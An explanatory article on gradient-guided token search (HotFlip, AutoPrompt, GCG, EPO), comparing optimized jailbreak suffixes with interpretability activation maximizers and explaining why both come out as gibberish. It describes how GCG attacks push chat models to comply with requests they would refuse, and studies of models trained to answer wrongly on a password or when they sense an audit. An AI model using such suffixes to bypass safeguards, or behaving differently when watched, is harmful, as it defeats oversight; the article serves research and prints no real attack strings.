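# Why optimized jailbreak suffixes and optimized feature-activating prompts both come out as gibberish

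## Two kinds of optimized gibberish

Discrete prompt optimization is the automated search for text that makes a language model do something specific. Researchers who study attacks use it to find adversarial suffixes, strings added to a request so that the model complies where it would otherwise refuse (a jailbreak). Researchers who study the inner workings of models use it to find activation maximizers, inputs that make one chosen internal part of the model as active as possible, in the hope of learning what that part responds to. Both groups use nearly the same algorithm, and unless they add further constraints, both usually end up with unreadable text.

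Here are two harmless strings from such searches:

```
OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent
onas books auored A gateway URL:** EzAzureongeOm orn Yorker OKnote?).
```

The upper string is an activation maximizer. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) searched for twelve-token prompts that strongly activate a single neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. This string raises the neuron's activation to 6.71, while a more readable string from the same run, "HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting", leaves it at about zero.

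The lower one imitates an ordinary request. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, began with "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website" and collected texts that the smaller model Pythia-1.4B writes after it. Then they searched for another string after which the model would be as likely as possible to write those same texts. Their score is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie:

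score = average over the collected texts of [log P(text | original) − log P(text | substitute)]

A score of zero means that the two prompts have the same effect on the model. The name for such substitutes, "evil twins", comes from an earlier paper, *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023). In one example from that paper, the search replaced "Name two ways to aerate soil" with "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which scored 3.7. GPT-4, which had to guess the request from the sampled replies, offered "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which scored 19.4. The search had an advantage because it minimized this score directly and GPT-4 did not. Still, the example shows that a string doesn't have to be good English to substitute for an English request, or to do so better than a near-paraphrase.

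An evil twin replaces a harmless request, so it is not a jailbreak, whereas an adversarial suffix is added to a request that stays the same. But both are optimized for their effect on the model's reply, and both come from the same algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced as an attack. Evil twins are therefore reasonable examples to use in place of adversarial suffixes, which are better left unprinted.

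### From text to slopes

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 entries. Common words are single tokens and rarer words are split into several, which explains fragments like "OPLE". A search that picks tokens freely doesn't particularly favor putting pieces that form a word next to each other, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 2.4 × 10^56 strings of twelve tokens.

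The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (5,120 of them in Pythia-12B), and stores these lists as the rows of one large matrix. Looking up a token's row gives the same result as multiplying the matrix by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position and 0s everywhere else. In a vocabulary of four tokens (the, soil, star, ?), the one-hot vector for "soil" is (0, 1, 0, 0).

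The multiplication looks like a detour, but it has an advantage: a lookup has no slope and a multiplication does. Nothing in the arithmetic requires the entries to be 0 or 1, so one can ask how much the target would rise if the entry for "star" went up slightly. The answer is one component of the gradient with respect to the input. A single backward pass, the same calculation that drives the training of neural networks, yields that component for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used it to estimate the effect of exchanging one symbol for another:

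estimated change = slope for the new symbol − slope for the old one

The slope only estimates the effect of a swap, because it describes a small change and a swap replaces one token with another entirely. The search still has to run its most promising candidates through the model to measure their actual effect.

The target can be any quantity that has such a slope. For adversarial suffixes, Zou and colleagues chose the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request. An activation maximizer targets something inside the model. This may be the activation of a neuron, which is the number that a single unit in one of the layers outputs for a particular input. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to target the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an additional network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of numbers,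 nearly all of them zero at any one time. Each place in the list is a latent, which ideally corresponds to one feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally. One public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 16,384 latents. For the same model, *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes a latent that is active on text about magnets.

### How unexpected a string is

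A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of the tokens in a string, and perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy.

If a model gives the four tokens of a short string probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/20, their surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.00 nats. The average is 1.84, so the perplexity is e^1.84, or about 6.3. On average, each token was about as hard to predict as the roll of a die. If the third token instead had a probability of 1/100,000 and, for simplicity, the other three probabilities stayed the same, the perplexity would be 63. In a string of twelve tokens, the same substitution would only about double the perplexity, so reaching six figures takes more than one strange token.

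Thompson and colleagues measured twelve-token slices of the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 nats with a standard deviation of 1.1. A perplexity of about 40 is therefore ordinary for so short a text, and 121 is one standard deviation above the mean. The neuron string has a perplexity of 156,520, or 11.96 nats, which is seven and a half standard deviations above the mean. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,000, so Pythia-12B assigns this string's tokens a lower probability, on average, than random guessing would.

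### Fluent, readable, interpretable

High perplexity does not prove that such a string is unreadable, because people tend to use "readable" for three different properties. A string is fluent if a language model gives it low perplexity. It is readable if a person can follow it as ordinary text. An activation maximizer is interpretable if a person can tell from it what the feature responds to, even if it looks odd.

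Fluency and readability usually go together. For *ContextBench*, a benchmark for this kind of search, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 sentences that various methods had written into short stories. The ratings closely tracked negative cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The sentences came from GPT-4o and three methods that reward fluency, with none from plain GCG, so the correlation covers only the more fluent part of the range.

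Low perplexity does not guarantee that a string makes sense. Graham and colleagues point out that a string with very low cross-entropy may just repeat one word. In *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that their model assigned high probability to fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the start of a text, so a penalty meant to keep prompts fluent put those fragments in the first position. Thompson and colleagues, trying to make "AI" the next token, obtained "SIIS-A/B as opposed to the one that", which has a perplexity of 45.5, close to the average for real text of that length.

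A prompt can be interpretable without being fluent or readable. One neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B responds to "i.e." and to "for example", and Thompson and colleagues found that it responds even more strongly to the two combined, as in "ie for example". No careful writer would produce that phrase, but anyone who sees it can guess at once what the neuron responds to, probably faster than from a well-formed sentence with a single "for example" in the middle. Another of their prompts for this neuron ends in "example f.ie." and has a cross-entropy of 8.02 nats, a perplexity of about 3,000. It is neither fluent nor readable, but it still shows what the neuron responds to.

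An optimized prompt can also be fluent but uninformative. For a neuron in layer 27, Thompson and colleagues' search produced "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m", which has a perplexity of 62 and could come from a forum about a television show. A reader learns almost nothing from it about what the neuron does.

Human ratings suggest that the "ie for example" case is not an isolated one. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters judge prompts for 60 SAE latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). For prompts produced by GCG, which had no fluency constraint, ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645). The prompts that activated a latent more strongly than any example in the reference dataset were overwhelmingly interpretable. However, the raters could see an explanation of each latent and its top dataset examples,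 and one of the three was an author. Recognizing a known pattern is easier than guessing an unknown one, so the ratings are better evidence that gibberish can carry the pattern than that a newcomer would often spot it.

An attacker can use an unreadable suffix as long as it works, but an interpretability researcher needs a person to be able to learn something from the string. High perplexity may be a nuisance for that purpose, or it may not matter at all.

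### From attack to interpretability

The two kinds of search resemble each other because one descends from the other. Ebrahimi and colleagues' HotFlip (preprint 2017, conference paper 2018) used the one-hot gradient to find single-character changes that fool a text classifier. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to whole tokens to find out what BERT and RoBERTa had already learned. Their best prompt for sorting film reviews into positive and negative with RoBERTa added "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after the review. It reached 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% for a sensible prompt written by hand. Zou and colleagues call GCG a simple extension of AutoPrompt; the main change is that it considers swaps at every position rather than at one. Thompson and colleagues then built Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) directly on GCG, replacing the attack's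 target with an internal feature and adding a reward for fluency. With a single candidate prompt and the weight on fluency set to zero, EPO is GCG. Shabalin and colleagues were trying EPO on SAE latents by the middle of 2024, before Graham and colleagues, who present their 2025 work on 205 latents as the first of its kind. In 2026 Cardoso and colleagues compared four search methods on 486 latents, and *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) used gradient-guided prompt search to control a model's persona.

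Interpretability researchers adopted a search method used for jailbreak attacks, and that method may be why their prompts are also gibberish. The shared unreadability could instead come from the model or from the optimization targets.

If the search is to blame, then swapping tokens one at a time based on a rough estimate should spoil the text whatever the target, and a better search for the same target should produce readable text. HotFlip is a reason for caution about this explanation, because it chose its swaps by the same kind of gradient and its output stayed legible. It changed an average of 4.18% of the characters in a news item, and people who sorted the altered items by topic had a median accuracy of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% on the originals. The gradient alone therefore does not produce gibberish, but HotFlip started from real text and could make only a few changes, while the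 searches behind the two strings above could replace everything.

The gibberish may come from the model, if it reacts strongly to strings unlike anything in its training text. Such strings vastly outnumber sentences, so any sufficiently thorough search would find some. The gibberish may also come from the targets, if odd text gives them their highest values, in which case even a perfect search would return it. "ie for example" looks like such a case, because the neuron responds to both "ie" and "for example", which ordinary prose seldom uses together. More than one of these explanations may hold, and their relative importance may differ between a suffix that has to change a reply and a prompt that has to raise a single number.

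## The token search that both use

An image is an array of numbers, which makes it easy to search for one that strongly activates a chosen neuron. In gradient ascent, a program computes the slope of the activation with respect to every pixel, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats. The resulting image may not make sense to people. Shabalin and colleagues point out in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* that without extra smoothness constraints, the images are mostly noise or extreme contrast.

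Gradient ascent does not reliably raise the activation on text. A pixel can change from green to red through intermediate colors that are all valid pixels, but there is no such series of tokens between "green" and "red". A program can still run gradient ascent on the tokens' embeddings, which are vectors of numbers, but the resulting vectors may not match any token's embedding.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) measured this gap in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. They used Imaginet, a small recurrent network trained on 566,435 image captions, and optimized the embeddings of short phrases to activate single neurons. The optimized vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. After they replaced each vector with its nearest word, the phrases activated the neurons less strongly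 than phrases found by simply searching existing text.

### Blends of tokens

Another option is to optimize the one-hot vectors and let their entries take values between 0 and 1. A position in the prompt can then hold a blend of tokens, such as half "soil" and half "star", and the blend can change smoothly. Researchers call this a relaxation because it loosens the requirement that every position hold exactly one token.

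Poerner and colleagues tried three versions. The first put no restriction on the entries, and some became very large or negative, unlike anything in the network's training. The second used the softmax function, which makes the entries positive and scales them to add up to one, but the best blend may still be spread thinly over many tokens. The third, the Gumbel-softmax method, adds random noise, so that different tokens get the most weight in different passes. It also adds a temperature, which the program lowers step by step to concentrate the blend. Without the noise, a blend of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1 becomes roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at a temperature of 0.5. At 0.1, a single token has more than 99% of the weight.

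On 160 randomly chosen neurons, only the Gumbel-softmax version found phrases with higher activations than the search through existing text. One neuron helps the network to predict the word "umbrella". The best existing phrase for it was "a woman sitting under an", with an activation of 13.28, and the optimized phrase was "campbell lawn raincoat under an", with 17.54. For a neuron that responds to descriptions of food, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers" reached 48.44 and "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" reached 64.46. (The misspelling was already in the network's dictionary.)

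These phrases are interpretable, but nobody would write them. They predate GCG by five years and come from a method that never swaps one token for another, so GCG's search can't be the only source of unreadable text. Imaginet is so small, though, that it is only loosely comparable to modern models.

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the Gumbel-softmax method to BERT, a much larger language model that Google released in 2018. They started each search from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that activated the neuron most strongly. The final sentence often had a lower activation than the starting one, although a search that can change any word should at least match its starting point. To find out why, they tracked the activation of the blend and that of the real sentence formed by taking the heaviest token at each position. At high temperatures the blend's activation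 was well above the real sentence's, and the two converged as the temperature fell. Even a successful run, which raised an activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, quickly turned the sentence into gibberish.

They then made the task easier by letting the search change only one word. For one neuron, they checked every token in the vocabulary and found that "hands" gave the highest activation in that sentence. The search had given "hands" a very low weight early on and could not raise it again as the temperature fell. By the end it could choose only between the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. Evidently, a token's contribution to a blend of tokens is a poor predictor of its effect when used alone.

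Bäuerle and Wexler also found a neuron that responds strongly to "for" but only weakly to the tokens with the most similar embeddings. If only one token produces a high activation, a gradient measured some distance away may not reflect it. The method worked poorly for single neurons, but fairly well when they used it to recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer.

Graham and colleagues describe such relaxations as partial successes on smaller language models. On larger ones, attackers had the same difficulty as interpretability researchers. Zou and colleagues tested GCG and two relaxation methods, one based on Gumbel-softmax, on making a chat model output an exact string. Neither relaxation method succeeded on any of the 100 strings, while GCG succeeded on 88 with Vicuna-7B and 57 with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

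### Estimating the effect of a swap

GCG does without blends. Its prompt consists of real tokens at every step, and the gradient only helps to decide which tokens to try next. Let g be the gradient of the target with respect to the embedding at one position, which is a list with as many numbers as the embedding. The estimated effect of a swap at that position is

estimated change = (new embedding − old embedding) · g

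where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the estimate in this form. It gives the same number as the difference between two slopes in HotFlip, because the slope for a token's one-hot entry equals that token's embedding dotted with g. *GlitchMiner* (2024) credits AutoPrompt with better predictions than HotFlip partly because AutoPrompt uses embedding gradients and not one-hot gradients. For a model that looks up its embeddings in a matrix, however, the two kinds of gradient rank the tokens identically.

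The estimate saves a lot of computation. A twelve-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 600,000 single swaps, and measuring each one would take a separate run of the model. Estimating them all takes one forward pass, one backward pass and many dot products. Wallace and colleagues found that computing the dot products for the entire vocabulary took less computation than one forward pass for every model they considered.

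Subtracting the old token's embedding shifts every candidate's estimate at a given position by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. Shin and colleagues therefore left it out of AutoPrompt. HotFlip needs it because it searches for the best swap across the whole text, which requires comparing candidates at different positions.

The estimate would be exact if the target changed at a constant rate between the old embedding and the new one. In a real model the rate varies, and the points in between are blends that don't correspond to any token. The estimate does badly on targets like Bäuerle and Wexler's neuron for "for".

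### AutoPrompt, GCG and EPO

HotFlip mostly relies on the estimate and uses a beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at each step, to find swaps that work well together. AutoPrompt picks one position in the prompt, uses the estimate to shortlist k tokens for it, then runs the model once with each and keeps the best. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), which reuses the algorithm, picks the position at random and ignores any candidate that doesn't improve on the current prompt.

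GCG considers every position at once:

1. Run the current prompt through the model and compute the gradient at every position that may change.
2. At each of these positions, list the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. Draw B swaps at random from all the lists. Each one changes a single token of the current prompt.
4. Run all B altered prompts through the model and measure the target exactly.
5. Make the best of them the new prompt and start again.

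Zou and colleagues optimized 20 tokens with k = 256 and B = 512. The lists together hold 5,120 swaps, and GCG measures about a tenth of them at each step, or 256,000 measurements over 500 steps. In their version, GCG moves to the best prompt in the batch even if that prompt is worse than the current one. Some later versions, such as the one in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), keep the old prompt when no candidate improves on it.

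The choice of position matters a great deal. With the same batch size, GCG produced 88 of the 100 exact strings on Vicuna-7B and 57 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt produced 25 and 3. A likely reason is that AutoPrompt can use an entire batch on a position where the existing token is already about as good as any other. GCG tests replacements across the whole prompt and chooses the position based on the results.

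EPO applies the same procedure to a population of M prompts. In each round, it computes a gradient for each prompt, makes r altered copies of each, and selects the best copies under M slightly different objectives to form the next population. Thompson and colleagues used 8 prompts with 32 copies each over 300 rounds, a total of 76,800 measurements, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

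| | AutoPrompt | GCG | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions open to change in one step | one | all | all |
| Candidates | top k at that position | top k at every position | top k at every position of each prompt |
| Measured exactly | all k | B drawn at random | r drawn at random per prompt |
| Kept | the best one | the best one | the best one for each of M objectives |
| Published settings | k = 10 or 100, 3–6 tokens | k = 256, B = 512, 20 tokens | k = 512, r = 32, M = 8, 12 tokens |

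The table gives AutoPrompt's settings for classifying film reviews. *GlitchMiner* explains the large batches in AutoPrompt and GCG as a way to compensate for inaccurate gradient estimates, since a search that tests many tokens can find a good one even if the gradient often picks the wrong one.

### Two targets for one loop

The two kinds of search run the same loop and differ in the quantity that they maximize:

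reply target: log P(reply | prompt) = log P(first token | prompt) + log P(second token | prompt, first token) + …

feature target: f(prompt), the activation of the chosen neuron, latent or direction

A reply target can be any text. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to look for prompts that make chat models write ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and business emails. One target was "Thanks for letting me know about the change in this deal." The search began with 20 exclamation marks and ran for 1,000 steps. On Vicuna-7B, it found prompts that produced the exact target for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences, 40% of the headlines and 35% of the emails.

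For an adversarial suffix, the target opening also repeats the request. Zou and colleagues explain that if the target were just "Sure", the search might find a suffix that tells the model to ignore the request and tell a joke instead, and the model would agree to that. Such a suffix could be ordinary English. Including the request in the target rules out this shortcut.

To maximize a feature, the search needs a token position at which to measure its activation. Cardoso and colleagues use the last token of the prompt. The search also needs a nonzero gradient, which can be a problem for SAE latents because they are exactly zero on most text. If a latent stays at zero however the input changes slightly, the gradient is zero and can't guide the search. When Shabalin and colleagues maximized two latents at once, they added a constant before the cutoff at zero so that an inactive latent would still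 have a gradient.

Some targets fall between the two kinds. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that made "dog" the most likely next token, and measured its lead over the strongest alternative. They had to forbid prompts containing "dog" because the search otherwise tended to repeat the word several times.

EPO's full objective subtracts a penalty for surprising text from the activation:

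objective = f(prompt) − λ × cross-entropy of the prompt

The M objectives differ only in the weight λ. If λ is zero, the penalty disappears and the objective is just f. If M is also 1, the population is a single prompt, and EPO replaces it with the altered copy that scores best on f. EPO's occasional restarts, which delete all but one member of the population, then have no effect. With these settings, EPO is GCG with r in place of B.

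### One step by hand

A small invented model shows how a search can go wrong if it relies on the estimate alone, and how measuring corrects the error. The model has a vocabulary of five tokens, and each token's embedding has two numbers. The first measures how closely the token relates to plants, and the second measures how much it sounds like an instruction.

| Token | Plants | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
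| soil | 2 | 0 |
| please | 0 | 1 |
| sow | 1 | 2 |
| click | −2 | 3 |
| star | −1 | 0 |

The target is a neuron that responds to gardening instructions. It adds up each column over the prompt's three tokens and multiplies the two totals. If either total is zero or negative, the activation is zero. The multiplication makes the neuron nonlinear.

The search starts from "soil soil please", which has a plant total of 4 and an instruction total of 1. The activation is their product, 4. A small increase in either total would raise the activation by that increase times the other total, so the gradient g is (1, 4), with plants first. The gradient is the same at all three positions in this model, but it would differ between positions in a real one.

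Dotting each embedding with g gives 10 for "click" (−2 × 1 + 3 × 4), 9 for "sow", 4 for "please", 2 for "soil" and −1 for "star". With k = 2, the list at every position consists of "click" and "sow", so six swaps are available:

| Swap | Estimated change | New totals | New activation | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soil → click, at position 1 or 2 | 10 − 2 = +8 | 0 and 4 | 0 | −4 |
| soil → sow, at position 1 or 2 | 9 − 2 = +7 | 3 and 3 | 9 | +5 |
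| please → click, at position 3 | 10 − 4 = +6 | 2 and 3 | 6 | +2 |
| please → sow, at position 3 | 9 − 4 = +5 | 5 and 2 | 10 | +6 |

The swap with the highest estimate switches the neuron off, while the best swap has the lowest estimate in the table. The estimates are wrong because they treat the two totals as if they changed separately. Replacing "soil" with "click" adds 3 to the instruction total, which would be worth 12 if the plant total stayed at 4, but it also reduces the plant total to 0.

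If GCG measures all six swaps, it moves to "soil soil sow". If it draws only three different swaps, it has an even chance of missing the best one. AutoPrompt finds the best swap only if it picks the third position. At either of the other two, the highest activation it can reach is 9. A search that followed the estimate without measuring anything would lower the activation from 4 to 0.

Two more steps of GCG, again measuring every listed swap, lead to "sow soil sow" with an activation of 16 and then to "sow sow sow" with 18. No three-token prompt has a higher activation in this model, so even a perfect search would return the same word three times. Shabalin and colleagues found similar repetition in real searches, where some of the prompts with the highest activations for a latent that responds to "quite" just repeated that word many times.

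### How reliable the estimate is for features

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on 50 SAE latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they took the two recorded GCG runs that had ended with the highest and lowest activations. At each step of these runs, they generated 128 new swaps. Half used tokens drawn from the 1,024 with the best estimates, and half used tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability at that position. They then noted which swaps raised the activation above that of the recorded prompt.

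The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the list of 1,024, whereas an accurate estimate would have concentrated them near the top. A token near the bottom was nearly as likely to help as one near the top. However, the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement, so a large gain was more likely there.

The near-even spread concerns only the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, which are the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. Cardoso and colleagues also tried tokens drawn at random from the entire vocabulary, and found that helpful ones were more common at better ranks. So the estimate helps somewhat in discarding unpromising tokens, but little in choosing among the promising ones.

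Among the tokens to which Gemma assigned high probability, many of the helpful ones ranked very well, but a second cluster ranked at the very bottom. Cardoso and colleagues found that this cluster was mostly punctuation and formatting. The estimate is systematically too low for such tokens, even where they raise the activation, and it seems to be too high for certain common ones.

Comparing GCG with BEAST, a search that doesn't use the gradient, helps show how much the gradient contributes overall. BEAST builds a prompt by adding tokens sampled from the model's own predictions and keeping the prompts with the best scores. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST on 56.4% of the 486 latents in their main comparison. GCG did better in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. Overall, this is a modest advantage for a method built around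 the gradient. They tested only feature targets, so the estimate may not be equally reliable for replies.

### What the noise does to the choice of tokens

GCG tests every swap in a batch, about 500 with Zou and colleagues' settings, and accepts the one that scores best. A bad gradient estimate therefore cannot by itself put a useless token into the prompt. An odd-looking token in the finished string scored better than the other candidates when it was added, although later swaps may have made it redundant.

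The noise affects which tokens are tested. Under the same settings, the best of the 5,120 listed swaps has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being in the batch. When it is missing, the search chooses a different swap, and the next gradient is computed for a different prompt. Helpful tokens are scattered throughout the list, so there are usually many swaps that could be chosen, depending on the draw. This is one reason two runs from the same starting prompt can end in unrelated strings. The draw doesn't favor tokens that would make sense in the sentence. If only three of the 256 tokens listed for a position fit grammatically, about one in 85 of the swaps drawn for that position will be grammatical, and a grammatical swap must still produce a higher activation than all the others to be chosen.

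Punctuation may be at a particular disadvantage, because the estimate tends to rank a comma too low to reach the list even where it would raise the activation and suit the text. GCG's strings are still often full of punctuation, but those marks are there for their effect on the target rather than to mark the end of a clause.

Thompson and colleagues report that a shorter list (a smaller k) makes the search converge faster but leaves the prompts significantly less fluent, even though their objective includes the fluency penalty. They base this on experience rather than a systematic comparison. A small k ties the search more closely to the gradient's highest-ranked tokens, so the report suggests that those tokens are less likely than others to suit the text around them. Thompson and colleagues used k = 512 to find activation maximizers and k = 32 in their work on attacks, so part of any difference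 in fluency between the two kinds of string may come from the choice of k rather than from the targets.

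## Why the search leaves readable text

GCG's objective doesn't reward readable text, so its output can be readable only if readable strings are common among those it might reach or happen to score well. Readable strings are extremely rare, and the search often misses them even when they score well because of the way it moves.

### How little of the space is text

At the average of 3.7 nats per token that Thompson and colleagues found for the Pile, Pythia-12B gives a typical twelve-token slice a probability of about e^(−12 × 3.7), or e^−44.4. If every slice of ordinary text had this same probability, there could be only about e^44.4 of them, or 2 × 10^19, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. A uniform choice among 50,000 tokens has a surprise of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, per token, which corresponds to e^(12 × 10.8) possible strings. The share of typical text is then

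share = e^(12 × 3.7) / e^(12 × 10.8) = e^(−12 × 7.1) ≈ 10^−37

Treating all ordinary text as equally probable is a crude approximation. The standard deviation of 1.1 nats per token adds up to about 13 nats over a slice, so two ordinary slices can differ in probability by a factor of half a million. An upper limit on the number of strings avoids this assumption. Any twelve-token string with a cross-entropy below c nats per token has a probability above e^(−12c), so there can be at most e^(12c) such strings. Thompson and colleagues treat prompts below 6 nats per token, about two standard deviations above the mean, as within the range of ordinary text. Even by this generous standard, text makes up less than one part in 10^25 of all twelve-token strings.

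Even when a target is hard to meet, text makes up a tiny share of the strings that meet it. Suppose only one string in a trillion strongly activates some neuron. That leaves about 2 × 10^44 strings, and even if they included all 2 × 10^19 typical slices of text, only one in 10^25 would be text. Unless something steers the search toward text, it has practically no chance of ending there.

GCG's strings are about as surprising as this would suggest. Cherepanova and Zou found that prompts optimized to make LLaMA-2-7B write a chosen sentence had an average surprise of 11.7 nats per token, compared with 11.6 for strings of random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts. Their searches started from a row of exclamation marks, so the disorder did not come from a random starting prompt.

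Counting can't be the whole explanation, because the result also depends on the model. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) includes a small comparison of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using prompts of two to eight tokens optimized to produce a given two-token output. Although the objective had no fluency term, GPT-J's prompts had a lower log perplexity at every length, by 1.8 on average. The two models share a vocabulary, so the number of possible strings was the same for both. However, larger models are generally better at predicting text, which may explain part of the gap.

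### Whether gibberish scores higher

The count doesn't show which strings score best, and most gibberish scores badly. Thompson and colleagues picked random directions in Pythia-12B's activations and used EPO to search for prompts that pushed the model's internal state as far as possible in each direction. They estimated that matching EPO's results by drawing random prompts would take around a trillion attempts, so an optimized string is very unusual even among gibberish.

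Ordinary text did surprisingly well on the same test. When Thompson and colleagues considered only EPO prompts below 6 nats, the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile scored slightly higher than those prompts, so EPO had not found the best fluent prompts. Without the limit, EPO's prompts scored highest.

Evil twins allow a cleaner test because the best answer is known in advance. The original request scores zero, and no substitute can score lower. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues ran the search on 100 requests to Vicuna-7B, and the original beat GCG's substitute almost every time. For "Describe the star formation process", the search returned "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which scored 4.4. The search failed to find a readable prompt with a perfect score, so better performance can't explain why its result was gibberish.

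Whether gibberish makes a model more likely to produce an exact sentence than a plain instruction to repeat it depends on the model. Cherepanova and Zou compared the two, using only gibberish prompts that had succeeded. On LLaMA-2-7B, with sentences from Wikipedia, the typical probability of each target token was 55% after gibberish and 15% after the instruction (an average surprise of 0.60 and 1.9 nats). On Vicuna-7B, it was 77% after gibberish and 91% after the instruction (0.26 and 0.09 nats).

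Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna's extensive training on user conversations may explain the difference. The comparison also favors gibberish, because the readable prompt was a single wording that nobody had optimized. Another English instruction might have done better on LLaMA-2.

### Words that need several tokens

Thompson and colleagues point out that a search that changes one token at a time has trouble finding an important word made of two tokens. If a tokenizer splits "sundial" into "sund" and "ial", a search starting from "garden clock" must pass through "sund clock" or "garden ial" to reach "sundial".

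EPO's fluency penalty discourages both of these steps. If the misfit makes two of the twelve tokens 6 nats more surprising each, the average rises by 1 nat. With a penalty weight of 1, the activation must then immediately increase by more than 1 to compensate. GCG has no such penalty, but it picks half a word only if that raises the activation more than every other swap in the batch. If the neuron responds only to the complete word, half of it has no effect, and GCG will pick an unrelated token instead.

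Testing pairs of swaps would solve this in principle, but twelve tokens allow 66 pairs of positions with 2.5 billion combinations each. That makes 165 billion double swaps, about two million times the number of prompts that a full EPO run measures.

Graham and colleagues tested an extreme case of this problem by training three versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer multiple-choice science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The researchers then used EPO and GCG to search for text that made wrong answers more likely, and checked whether that text contained the password.

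| Password | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Three tokens | 0% | 0% |

The evaluation covered about 50 texts per method, so the one-token results include only a few successes, and the difference between EPO and GCG means little. Zero successes on one longer password would also mean little, because EPO would fail 50 times in a row about 7% of the time even if its true success rate were 5.1%. At that rate, it would fail every time on both longer passwords only about 0.5% of the time, so the longer passwords probably were harder. All the searches started from the same sentence, "Hello and welcome and also good luck!", and other starting points might have given different rates.

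Graham and colleagues attribute the zeros to the lack of any reward until the complete password appears. Their scoring gave partial credit for part of a password, so scores of zero mean the searches apparently did not find even the word "flower" in the two harder versions. This fits the explanation, because "flower" on its own had no effect there, and nothing distinguished it from any other useless token during the search. The searches did cause some wrong answers in other ways, such as by putting a new question in front of the real one.

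The same search does much better when the target rewards partial progress. Another of Graham and colleagues' models gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. When EPO's target was the wrong answers, it never reproduced such a log. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a direction in the model's activations that indicates whether the trigger is present, and had EPO maximize that instead. The new prompts came much closer to the real trigger and caused wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This doesn't help to find an unknown trigger, because training the probe required examples of it. Still, the target's lack of feedback evidently contributed to the earlier failure, along with the single-token moves.

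Ordinary words are usually easier to find than a password, because common ones are single tokens and a feature that responds to a phrase often responds to part of it too. The difficulty mainly affects rarer words and fixed expressions, and it makes a search more likely to end up with tokens that each help on their own.

### Starting points and dead ends

A prompt is a local optimum if no single swap improves it, even though a better prompt exists several swaps away. A search that accepts only improvements can't leave such a prompt. GCG may get stuck before it reaches a local optimum, since it tests only a fraction of the possible swaps at each step.

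Cardoso and colleagues measured how much this matters on 50 SAE latents, with an emphasis on those that are hard for GCG. They ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts. Among runs with the same latent and starting prompt, the median gap between the best and worst final activations was 0.20 of the latent's highest activation in the reference dataset, and only the random choice of swaps could have caused it.

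One of the two starting prompts was text written by the model, and the other was a string of random tokens. Starting from the text led to higher activations in 62% of configurations, which is weak evidence that text is a better starting point. Cardoso and colleagues had chosen these two prompts because they gave the highest and lowest average activations out of six in an earlier comparison, so we would expect some difference between them regardless of their content.

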